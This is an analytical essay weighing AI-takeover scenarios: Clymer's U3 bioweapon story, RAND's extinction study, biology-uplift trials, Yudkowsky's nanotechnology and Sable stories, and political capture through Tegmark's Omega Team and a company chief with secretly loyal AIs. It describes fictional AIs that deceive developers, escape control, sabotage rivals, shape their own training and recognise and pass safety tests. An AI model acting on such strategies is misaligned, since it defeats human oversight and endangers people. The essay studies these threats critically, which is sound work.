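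A small calculation shows when haste makes sense. Suppose an attack today would succeed with probability 0.70. In a year's time it would succeed with probability 0.95, as long as nobody exposes or overtakes the AI first. (Both figures are invented.) Waiting is the better choice only if the chance of exposure or defeat during that year is below

1 − 0.70 / 0.95 ≈ 26%.

Agent-5's risk is far below that level, so it waits. U3 believes its risk is higher. In this example, capable rivals cut the AI's best chance of success from 95% to 70% but lead it to attack a year earlier.

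This complicates the argument about competition in *AI 2027*. People in that scenario lacked a capable, aligned AI outside the leading projects that could help them defend themselves. Clymer's story includes several such AIs, but they do not save anyone, because they cannot stop U3 themselves and the people who could do not believe them. An aligned AI's warning is useful only if officials can check it without trusting the company that built it.

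U3's haste is not fully convincing, though. By March it controls its developer's computers and is running in three foreign countries, and officials are already dismissing its accusers. It might have gained more by spending another year discrediting its rivals than by starting a fight with nuclear powers. Clymer never explains why U3 doesn't try to bargain with the misaligned AIs, as Agent-5 does. The aligned ones would presumably refuse, so they are U3's main reason to hurry.

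### Clymer's caveats

Clymer says at the start that the story is not a prediction. He does not expect AI to advance as quickly or be as hard to control as it is in the plot. He calls the story his "worst nightmare", one of the most devastating futures he finds disturbingly plausible.

Halfway through, just before the weapon appears, Clymer interrupts the story to complain about how hard it is to write. He was 22, had not studied biology seriously since high school, and was trying to devise a superintelligence's plan. He warns that his guesses are "probably wildly off". He had been tempted to stop there because the ending already seemed obvious to him, and he compares U3 to a chess grandmaster who is also a queen ahead.

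Clymer expects some readers to object that the experiments would take too long or that governments would react differently. He asks them to remember the difference between a blogger on a Sunday afternoon and a vast population of fast-thinking AIs. This is a reasonable defence of the details, since a beginner can predict that a grandmaster will win without predicting the moves. But we know that grandmasters beat beginners because they have done it many times, and no AI has ever fought a government. The same reply would also work against any practical objection, so it cannot make the plot more believable.

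Speed is one point on which the objection is strong. Clymer notes that in 2024 researchers thought a weapon like U3's was at least a decade away, but in his story U3 needs only months. He admits that many experiments take days however fast the AI thinks, and this is U3's biggest bottleneck in the story. If laboratory work could not be sped up that much, U3 would have to keep its secret for years while its rivals improved.

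### Could such a weapon decide the matter?

U3 calculates that some armed forces would survive the weapon and strike back, so it starts a war first and prepares hidden bases. The war is a precaution, since U3 expects to win without it. In early 2026, before the weapon exists, the narrator announces that humanity "has already lost". Clymer therefore puts the point of no return at the time when U3 controls its developer and has copies around the world. If he is right, the weapon only determines how U3 wins; otherwise, the outcome depends on what such a weapon could do.

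RAND, an American research organisation, studied a related question in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician set out to disprove their hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, and they considered only whether an AI could cause it, leaving aside whether it would want to.

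RAND examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. An AI that somehow launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would cause a cataclysm, but some people would probably survive. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, because people could move towards the poles. Much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable if somebody produced enough without being noticed. RAND considers this a true extinction threat but finds it "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in bringing it about, according to passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

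Disease is the route to extinction closest to Clymer's story. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. The team judged that an engineered disease could probably kill nearly everyone exposed to it. But many communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to find and kill them another way. The team could not determine whether disease was a likely route to extinction and did not rule it out.

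Vermeer concludes that extinction by AI is possible but would be immensely difficult to bring about, and that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. He opposes halting AI development because people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He supports AI safety research and measures such as better pandemic surveillance.

RAND's standard is much stricter than a takeover requires. Clymer's story ends with 3% of humanity, about 240 million people, still alive, so U3 would have failed by this standard. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, made the general point a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Conquerors rarely kill everybody. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the Dutch population. An AI that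 gained control by forcing a surrender could take as long as it liked over what it did next.

The objection is right, but Rotterdam is a poor example of it. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could enforce its orders. An epidemic provides no soldiers to enforce orders, and it would kill people who might otherwise have obeyed. In Clymer's story, one government gives in, while two others start launching missiles. U3 wins because it also has bases, factories and recruits.

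The RAND team lists four abilities an AI would need to cause extinction. A takeover does not require the first, but the other three still matter, and U3 lacks at least one of them.

| What RAND says an AI would need | U3 in Clymer's story |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | No. It wants control and keeps some people alive |
| Control of key physical systems | Yes, at first through companies that employ people |
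| The ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions | Yes, until it chooses to reveal itself |
| The ability to carry on without people | Not for several years, so it keeps human helpers |

Clymer gets around the fourth requirement by having U3 protect some of its workers, but this leaves open whether so few people could keep an AI running after such an attack. The third requirement is just as demanding. One reader commented under the story that people could not build a biological weapon without knowing it. In the story, an alarming result startles the staff, but they assume the research has gone wrong. U3's plan stays secret only if all of them make this assumption and nobody calls the authorities.

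### How much current AI helps with biology

The best public experiment on this took place in a Massachusetts laboratory between June and August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use only the internet. Each person had eight weeks to work alone on five tasks, which used harmless materials but required skills that somebody could misuse. The graders did not know who had used AI.

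The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 AI users did (5.2%), as did five of the other 76 (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small, and two more successes among the AI users would have put them ahead.

Other results favoured AI slightly. AI users had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant, and they tended to get further through the steps of each task. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users' opinion of the models fell over the weeks.

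So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result makes a very large benefit unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

Developers have also replaced all the models that participants used, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's o3 and, from partway through the study, GPT-5. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so the filters cannot explain the weak result. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result to estimate the worst that the most advanced AI could do.

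Both the trial and Clymer's story involve inexperienced people doing laboratory work with an AI's help. But the trial's participants had to work out what to ask, and they often could not tell when an answer was wrong. U3 directs its workers, so the trial may understate what an AI in charge of a laboratory could achieve. However, the trial's organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials. U3 has to obtain these without arousing suspicion, and the trial provides no evidence on how hard that would be.

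More recent evidence comes from Anthropic's assessments of its own models, which use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts whose skills are the main obstacle to developing new weapons. The higher threshold is the relevant one for Clymer's story, because the biological weapon U3 develops is new.

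In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. In September Anthropic came to the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

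*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review of the September decision, identified Anthropic's dependence on labour-intensive tests as a practical weakness. The reviewers knew of no automated test for the higher threshold newer than May. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November, so slow tests could easily fall behind new releases.

The September judgement is consistent with the trial, because more than a year of progress separates the models and a developer's assessment of what a model could do is different from a count of people who finished a task. Repeating the trial with current models would show how much the benefit has grown. Both kinds of evidence concern AI helping people who already have a goal, so neither directly answers the question in Clymer's story, where the AI has a goal that the people do not know.

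Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. These restrictions address misuse by people and could stop a customer from getting help with a weapon. They would do little against an AI like U3, which controls its developer's computers and could switch the safeguards off.

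### The story's conditions in late 2026

Almost all of Clymer's dates have passed. In the story, U3 turns against OpenEye in March 2026, and only 3% of humanity is alive by January 2027. Some of the general conditions he described do exist. AI agents can operate computers, and AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code while people direct the work. OpenEye is in roughly this position in the autumn of 2025, when U3 writes the code and humans choose the research. Developers also hold back or restrict models because people might misuse them, as OpenEye does with the model it releases before U3.

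Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that both companies have disclosed that AI agents left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, and that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations. In a similar event in Clymer's story, newspapers report that an AI agent has hacked another developer. This unsettles the public, but the race continues.

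Today's AI systems mostly lack the abilities that make U3 dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported in September. To do that, an AI would have to be far better at carrying out long plans by itself, hiding what it does, escaping supervision, getting into real-world systems and stopping people from switching it off. The report came out early in the year, so it does not cover the newest models. But no AI yet does research at a hundred times human speed, and none can replace nearly all office workers, as OpenEye's public assistant can by early 2026 in Clymer's story.

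Robots matter less in Clymer's story than in *AI 2027*. In August 2026 of the story, humans outnumber robots by a million to one, which would mean about 8,000 robots in the world. U3 needs few robots because people do its physical work, so today's shortage of robots is not much of an obstacle to this pathway.

The hardest condition to check is whether an AI already has hidden control of its developer. There is no sign of it, but U3 would not have left any. The best available evidence is indirect and concerns whether models are capable of such concealment. Anthropic argues in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, but it lists four limitations of this assessment. The models may be better at acting covertly than it believes, and they may recognise more often than it thinks that they are being tested. Their abilities and tendencies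 might change suddenly as models get larger. Some misalignment that appears only in particular situations may also be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

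## Yudkowsky's stories: a technology nobody can defend against

Clymer's U3 attacks with a biological weapon, a kind of threat that governments know about and can partly prepare for. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's stories, the AI invents something nobody has prepared for, because no human knows how to make it. The usual example is self-replicating nanotechnology, microscopic machines that build things, including copies of themselves. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on AI safety. He has told the story publicly several times, changing the AI's method but keeping the ending.

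### From "AGI Ruin" to the TED talk

Yudkowsky first posted "AGI Ruin", a long list of reasons to expect disaster, in June 2022. In the later edition, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI with some reasonable means of affecting the outside world, such as an internet connection, would have little difficulty becoming overwhelmingly powerful and would stop depending on anything humans run. In his example, the AI uses nanotechnology, obtaining its first tiny machines with help from people who don't know what they are working for. The machines multiply and spread unnoticed, and then everybody dies at once. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound because he expects a real superintelligence to do at least as well.

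In this version, the AI doesn't need a general to give it an army or years to earn people's trust. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 has to wait while human workers build the robots that will replace them, but an AI with self-replicating machines could skip that stage. People would also have no failed attack to learn from, so Yudkowsky says developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI capable of killing everyone.

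Yudkowsky's 2023 TED talk is much less specific. He had six minutes and a few days' notice, and he named no technology. He said he expected an AI to work out "strategies and technologies that can kill us quickly and reliably", rather than send robot armies with glowing red eyes, which people could at least fight. He called for an international ban on large training runs.

Afterwards the host asked Yudkowsky to sketch one or two possibilities, and he mentioned superhuman persuasion, new forms of biology, and machines made of materials far stronger than living cells. He warned that the further he went in this direction, the harder he would be to follow. He was clearer about the motive, saying that an AI that always wanted more of something would keep using up matter and energy, and people could die as a side effect. It might also kill them to stop them from building a rival superintelligence.

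### Sable

The longest version is the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky published in September 2025 with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. A fictional company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable, gives it a set of hard mathematical problems and lets it think for sixteen hours on 200,000 chips at once. The book estimates that a human would need 14,000 years to think that many thoughts, according to *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI in Context's notes to a video version of the story. Sable reasons in strings of numbers instead of English, and its thinking changes so much that an alarm fails to go off. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, but decides not to because a proof would attract attention.

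Scott Alexander summarises the rest of the plot in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. Sable influences its own training so that its new aims survive in the version that Galvanic releases to the public. Copies escape the company's control, acquire money and computing power, and recruit helpers, including people who think Sable is their boyfriend. Sable also sabotages other developers. It does not kill everyone at this point, because nobody would be left to maintain the data centres. It also puts off making itself much more intelligent, because it is not sure that a smarter successor would share its goals.

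Sable then secretly releases a disease that causes cancer. Desperate for treatments, people give Sable enormous amounts of computing power, and they put barely supervised AI to work across the economy to replace the lost labour. This goes fairly well for a while, but the disease keeps changing, so people can't safely stop. Eventually Sable solves its alignment problem and becomes a superintelligence. Once it has enough robots or nanotechnology, it no longer needs people. It then kills them, or they die as its industry makes the planet uninhabitable.

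| Version | How people lose | Whose help the AI needs | Role of nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI Ruin" (2022) | Everyone dies at once, without warning | A few people, briefly | The main example |
| TED talk (2023) | Quickly, by some unpredictable means | Not specified | One possibility among several, mentioned only in answer to a question |
| Sable (2025) | Disease, then dependence on AI, then superintelligence | Much of society, for a long time | Optional, and only at the end |

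Sable's story therefore belongs mostly to two other pathways. The disease is a covert weapon, and people respond to it by handing over power. Novel technology may complete the takeover, but an ordinary robot workforce would also be enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, part of the book's online supplement, that they chose this plot because they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. They think Galvanic could just as plausibly have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story would then have jumped straight to superintelligence. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they add that the story is only an illustration and that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book.

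Alexander likes the book but not the story. He objects mainly to the assumption that Sable can become much more intelligent by running on more chips at once. He knows of no technique that would allow this and thinks the book gives no reason to expect one. The assumption turns a world of many slowly improving AIs into one where a single AI suddenly becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with more moderate forecasters on exactly this point, and Alexander suspects they chose the assumption to favor their side.

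AI in Context left this ability and the reasoning in numbers out of its video. In the video, Sable is a scaled-up version of today's language models, running as many separate copies that think in words. These changes remove the exotic technology from the story, but they don't answer Alexander's larger question of why one AI would get so far ahead before its developer or anyone else's AI noticed.

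### Chess players and air conditioners

Yudkowsky doesn't commit himself to a method because he thinks the outcome is easier to predict than the steps leading to it. In the TED talk he compared a conflict with a superintelligence to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far better than any human. He can predict that Stockfish will win but not which moves it will make, because if he could predict those, he would play as well as it does. The book makes the same distinction between "hard calls" and "easy calls", as Steven Adler explains in a review of it. Anybody can predict that an ice cube in a glass of water will melt, even though nobody can predict the path of each molecule.

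If you sent the design of an air conditioner back to the eleventh century, builders could follow it perfectly and still be surprised by the cold air, because they would not know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that to explain social media to people in 1925, most of whom had never driven a car or listened to the radio, you would have to change their whole picture of the world.

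The air conditioner comparison is a good answer to anyone who rejects the risk because they can't imagine how an AI would win. A medieval engineer's failure to imagine refrigeration was not evidence against it. That failure wasn't evidence for refrigeration either, since perpetual motion machines would also have amazed people in the eleventh century and are impossible. The comparison shows that unknown methods may exist, but not that one of them would let an AI defeat the world.

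The chess analogy is supposed to fill that gap by giving a reason to expect a particular winner. But Stockfish starts with the same pieces as its opponent. If it had only a king and two pawns against a full set, a careful amateur would beat it. An AI at the start of a takeover is closer to that position, because it has no factories or soldiers and runs on electricity that people supply. The outcome therefore depends on how much intelligence can make up for a lack of resources.

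Yudkowsky answers that intelligence produces new technology, and that technology wins conflicts. An AI that could invent and build something like nanotechnology would soon overcome a lack of resources. The chess argument therefore depends on whether an AI could develop such technology. That is a question about science and engineering, and it is why people have argued so much about his nanotechnology example.

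### Does the example matter?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that their argument does not depend on nanotechnology. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, also in the supplement, they expect a superintelligence to find some technology at least as powerful, but write that this guess "isn't critical" to the book. They think humanity would lose even if no such technology were possible. Logically, the general claim can survive without the example, because "it finds some way to win" must be at least as probable as "it wins with nanotechnology". For the same reason, *For FAI*, an older forum post, objects to bringing nanotechnology into the argument. It calls nanotechnology a burdensome detail that makes the danger sound more plausible while making the story less probable.

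If the nanotechnology example fails, how much that weakens the general claim depends on why it fails. Suppose ten technologies could each give an AI a decisive advantage, and each has an independent 10% chance of being possible and quick to develop. The probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If nanotechnology is impossible because of some peculiarity of chemistry, the other nine still give a probability of 61%. But if it fails because every new technology takes years of experiments, however clever the inventor, the other nine are also less likely to work. If their chances halved to 5% each, the probability that at least one works would fall to 37%.

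A reader commenting on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a critique of the nanotechnology example, pointed out that the version of the story in which everyone dies without warning depends on it. To survive after suddenly killing everyone, an AI needs a way to make chips and electricity without the worldwide network of mines, factories and workers that supplies them now. Self-replicating machines would provide one. Without them, the AI has to build robots or keep people working for it, as Agent-5, U3 and Sable all do. If nanotechnology turned out to be impossible, a takeover would still be possible, but it would take longer and be easier to notice.

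### Is such a technology possible?

The best argument that such a technology is possible comes from biology. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that algae are already microscopic, solar-powered factories that copy themselves in less than a day. The ribosome, a structure inside every living cell, assembles almost any protein from coded instructions. They think engineers could do much better, because evolution can only make small changes that are useful at every step. For example, birds evolved over millions of years, but aircraft carry loads ten thousand times as heavy at more than ten times the speed.

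Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on attempts to calculate what physics allows. The engineer Eric Drexler analysed machines built atom by atom in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. In 1998 Rob Freitas designed an artificial red blood cell that, on paper, would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a real one of the same volume. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that machines like Drexler's could double in number every hour. At that rate, one machine would become nearly 17 million in a day. An AI with a lead of a few months could then leave every competitor behind, including other AIs.

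None of this shows that anyone could build the first machine, and the one serious attempt to start went badly. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal describes the Nanofactory Collaboration, which began work in the early 2000s and hoped to be selling nanofactories by 2030. The group published calculations about how to place carbon atoms on diamond, but only one experimental team joined, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. After ten months, the team had only a few images of a diamond surface, which were too blurry to show whether an atom was in the right place. The team switched to silicon, which went better, and work on diamond had mostly stopped by 2013.

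Titotal guesses that this kind of nanotechnology is at least 60 years away at the current pace of research, if it ever comes. Moriarty also considers Yudkowsky's scenario extremely remote. Enthusiasts have been far too optimistic before, including Yudkowsky, who in 1999 expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010.

Others who have studied the subject are cautious. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* calls it "highly uncertain" whether self-replicating machines of this kind are possible. *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research* puts the chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040, without AI that transforms the world first, at 1–2%, and predicts clear warning signs during a long development period.

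The two sides are partly talking about different things. Living cells prove that self-replicating machines can exist, and it would be surprising if evolution had found the best possible design. The failure with diamond involved one material and one small team. It is little evidence about what is eventually possible, but it is strong evidence against getting quickly from a design on paper to a working machine, and speed is the important part for a takeover.

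### Can thinking replace experiments?

"AGI Ruin" claims that an AI much smarter than people could learn from much less evidence. In Yudkowsky's most famous example, a superintelligence watching a film of a falling apple might be considering Einstein's theory of gravity by the third frame. A reader who quotes this in the comments on the newsletter Understanding AI objects that people repeat the example without understanding the theory or the arguments for it.

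The claim has a sound idea behind it. Each yes-or-no observation can at best rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so twenty well-chosen ones could pick out one theory from a million. But an observation only helps if the theories predict different results. Near the Earth's surface, the predictions of Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity differ by roughly one part in a billion, far too little to see in a film of an apple. A brilliant viewer might think of Einstein's theory, but would still need a precise instrument to test it.

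Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some waiting is unavoidable. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they describe a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast cuts the travelling to twelve minutes, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times as fast. Similarly, a civilisation that thinks a thousand times as fast as ours would not necessarily invent things a thousand times as fast.

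Titotal's 60 years give a rough test of how much this matters. Suppose an AI thinks a thousand times as fast as human researchers but can't speed up physical work, such as building equipment and running experiments. The last column of the table assumes that the AI also does physical work in a tenth of the time, because it chooses its experiments better and runs more of them at once.

| Share of the 60 years that is physical work | Time needed with faster thinking | Time needed with faster thinking and a tenth of the physical work |
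|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 years | 3 years |
| 10% | 6 years | 8 months |
| 1% | 8 months | 6 weeks |

Nobody knows which row is right. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would be at least 10,000 times as fast as a human, but that would barely change the first two rows. The outcome depends mainly on how much physical work the project needs and how far intelligence can reduce that work. They consider the project "mostly" a matter of thinking, which would put it near the bottom of the table.

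A critic of takeover stories, writing on an online forum, doubts that an AI could quickly develop a technology nobody can defend against. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first design to large-scale production, and new technology also needs special materials, precise equipment and skills that people learn only on the job. The number of scientific papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years without any obvious acceleration in progress. The critic also doubts that the game of Go is a useful precedent, because AlphaZero, an AI that taught itself Go in about a day, could practice by playing unlimited games against itself, and scientific research can't be done that way.

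One person replied to the critic by comparing a superintelligence to a speedrunner, who finishes a video game far faster than a good player, without cheating, by knowing exactly what to do and wasting very little time. They also argued that intelligence and experience can partly replace each other, and that an AI needs only one powerful technology for which intelligence is enough. They expected nanotechnology to arrive between a day and five years after AI reached roughly human level.

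That range includes completely different stories. Nobody could react if the work took a day, but if it took five years, the AI would have to keep a large research project secret while other developers caught up. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* makes the related objection that the AI would need help from top laboratories run by people. Somebody there might ask what the work was for. An AI that expected to need ten years would probably choose another pathway.

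### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

The forum critic also complains that many writers define a superintelligence as having whatever abilities their story requires. "AGI Ruin" is open to this charge because its central claim concerns an AI with "sufficiently high" cognitive powers. If an AI tried to invent a decisive technology and failed, somebody could always say its powers were not high enough. The claim would then be true by definition, and we would learn nothing from it about AIs that anyone is likely to build. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put this complaint in the title of their critique of the book. The critique, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, is on a reading list in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*.

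By definition, a superintelligence would be better than human engineers at designing machines. We would need separate evidence that it could design a particular machine in a given time, and that the machine would be enough to defeat everybody else.

In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), the research group Epoch AI observes that people have thought hard about how capable AIs might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It proposes that researchers choose a technology, state exactly what the AIs can do, and then estimate how long those AIs would need to develop it.

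This also deals with part of the chess argument. We can't model a superintelligence, but we can imagine a billion AIs about as good as top human experts. If they could develop nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If they probably couldn't, we would at least know which extra ability the story depends on.

Such estimates have worked before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could get a rocket into space, 41 years before one reached it. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples and that a list of failures might be less encouraging. It also knows of only one public analysis of the kind it wants, an estimate that robots could double a solar power system within weeks. Drexler and Freitas calculated what finished machines could do, but not how much work it would take to make the first one. Until somebody estimates that, the claim that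 a superintelligence could make one quickly is mostly a judgement about how powerful intelligence is.

### Proofs and proteins in 2026

AI did far more original science in 2026 than it did when Yudkowsky wrote "AGI Ruin". Its greatest successes were in mathematics. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, from July, discusses a counterexample that AI found to a long-standing conjecture in algebra. That result became public, whereas the fictional AI Sable hides its ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This difference is slightly reassuring, but it is weak evidence about what a misaligned AI with more to lose would do.

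Successes like this settle one old argument in Yudkowsky's favour, because they show that AI can go beyond what humans already know and solve, by thinking, problems that defeated generations of experts. The belief that AI can only recombine human ideas is therefore no longer a good reason to doubt the danger, though there may be others.

But thinking alone can achieve more in mathematics than in any other subject. A mathematician needs no laboratory, and a finished argument is either right or wrong. Tao noted that the Jacobian counterexample was extremely quick to verify, although a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. An AI working on such problems can try thousands of ideas and discard the bad ones within hours. It can't check the design of a new machine this way, because the machine may break down for reasons missing from the designer's theory.

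Protein design is a better test of the dispute. In November, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Biologists usually use specialised models for this, and such models helped supply sequences and choose candidates in OpenAI's work too. In laboratory tests, some of the proteins showed signs of binding to their intended molecules, across five targets. About one design in nine succeeded, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*.

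This result offers some support to both sides. A model with no special training in biology designed molecules that worked in the real world, which supports Yudkowsky's view that general intelligence carries over to physical engineering. But 89% of the designs failed, and OpenAI needed a laboratory to find out which ones. It would presumably have left out the failures if the models could have identified them in advance.

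A calculation shows how much laboratory testing helps. Suppose a device needs ten new proteins, each with an independent 11% chance of working. An AI that designed all ten without testing any would have a 0.11¹⁰ chance of success, or about one in four billion. If it could test each protein separately and try again, it would need an average of 1 / 0.11 ≈ 9 attempts per protein, or about 91 in total. Better designs would reduce the need for testing. If each protein had a 90% chance of working, an untested device would work about a third of the time.

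Yudkowsky's claim about learning from little evidence would look much stronger if the AI models' success rate came close to 100% on molecules unlike any that scientists have studied. At 11%, the models still depend on tests, even with decades of laboratory data in their field to draw on. Yudkowsky cites AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, against critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could predict them. But AlphaFold 2 also needed laboratory data, and learned from more than 100,000 known structures. No comparable collection exists for self-replicating nanotechnology, because nobody has built any.

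GPT-6.2 is not a superintelligence, and a superintelligence might succeed where GPT-6.2 failed. But its failures show that an AI can be extraordinary at mathematics while its designs for physical things still usually fail. An AI with that mix of abilities would have to run a great many experiments to develop a weapon nobody could resist, and it would need a laboratory where it could run them unnoticed.

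## Political capture: ruling through an office or a trusted adviser

An AI that controlled a government could use the state's existing army, police and budget, so it would not need a secret laboratory or a new weapon. Westover's *Preventing AI's from Taking Over the World* covers this pathway in only a few lines. The fullest narratives about it describe people using an AI to take power for themselves, but they still cover most of the steps a misaligned AI would have to take.

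### The variants

In Westover's outline, an AI might persuade voters to elect it, or a human puppet, as president. It might instead persuade a sitting president to defer to it on everything. To control the world, it would then have to repeat this in other countries or use the first to dominate the rest.

An AI that stood for election openly would need millions of people to want an AI in charge, and a constitution that allowed it. If it backed a human puppet instead, voters would only have to like the puppet, but the puppet would have to stay obedient after winning. An AI that advised a sitting leader would need to convince only that leader and perhaps a few aides, but it could lose all its influence if the leader died, lost an election or stopped listening.

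Capturing one country may not be enough to take over the world. If an AI governed the United States through its president, China and Russia would still have their own armies and nuclear weapons, and perhaps their own AIs. They could refuse its demands, and they might join forces if they found out that an AI was making them. Westover therefore thinks capturing one country is a more plausible route to world takeover if that country has a decisive strategic advantage.

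If one country had a decisive strategic advantage, the AI would need to capture only that country's government. Otherwise, it might have to capture every government able to stop it. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. If the AI had an independent 50% chance of capturing each of their governments (an invented figure), its chance of capturing all nine would be 0.5⁹, or about 0.2%. At 90% each, it would be about 39%. This calculation exaggerates the difficulty, because an AI that several governments already consulted could work on all of them at once. It could also bargain with a rival it could not capture, though it would then have to share power.

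### Tegmark's Omega Team

The physicist Max Tegmark opened his book *Life 3.0* with a story about taking over the world mostly through elections, which Nautilus reprinted as *The Last Invention of Man*. A secretive group inside a technology company, the Omega Team, builds an AI named Prometheus that is extremely good at programming other AIs. They start it one Friday morning, and by that night it has improved itself enough to earn money from small online jobs. It moves on to animated films and series, and within three months the Omegas' media company is taking in more than $100 million a day. Other companies then sell Prometheus's inventions, such as better batteries and solar panels. Hardly anyone realises that the same people own all these companies.

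The Omegas turn to politics within a year. They launch free news channels without advertising, hire excellent journalists and expose local corruption. In divided countries they run a separate channel for each side. After about two years, these channels have become the most trusted news sources, and the Omegas start using them to change people's minds. They promote a programme that includes democracy, tax cuts, free trade and lower military spending. Its hidden purpose is to weaken everyone else who has power. Parties with this programme win landslides in one country after another, and almost nobody knows that Prometheus chose the candidates. Finally, an alliance funded by the Omegas' companies has a larger budget than all governments combined and acts as a world government.

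The most convincing part is how cheaply the Omegas buy goodwill. In the story, the poorest half of humanity earned about 4% of the world's income before Prometheus, so a business empire with a fifth of the world's income could double their incomes by spending a fifth of its revenue. Voters would have good reasons to support the empire even if they knew who owned it.

The secrecy is harder to believe. Tax authorities, journalists and foreign intelligence services would have years to trace the ownership of some of the world's largest companies, and Tegmark relies on clever lawyers and a disinformation campaign to stop them. He also says little about armies. The few dictators who resist fall to coups or uprisings, but he does not explain what would happen if one had nuclear weapons. The Omegas never conquer anyone, so their lead in money and technology must be enough to give them a decisive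 strategic advantage.

### The company chief with secretly loyal AIs

The AI Futures Project's October 2025 scenario, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025), returns to OpenBrain, the fictional AI developer in *AI 2027*, but supposes that the company's AIs end up with the goals their developers give them. In July 2027 the chief executive fears that the government will soon push him aside. He has private access to a version of Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no record of their conversations. In August he uses it to make the company's next AIs secretly loyal to him. He gets the access he lacks from a few compliant employees by telling them he is investigating spies.

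Later that year the government creates an Oversight Committee and takes away the chief's special access, but by then the new AIs are already loyal to him. They make their successor, Agent-5, loyal to him too. In 2028 Agent-5 and the committee persuade the government to merge the rival American projects into OpenBrain's. The heads of those projects are suspicious and insist on testing Agent-5, but it recognises the tests and passes them.

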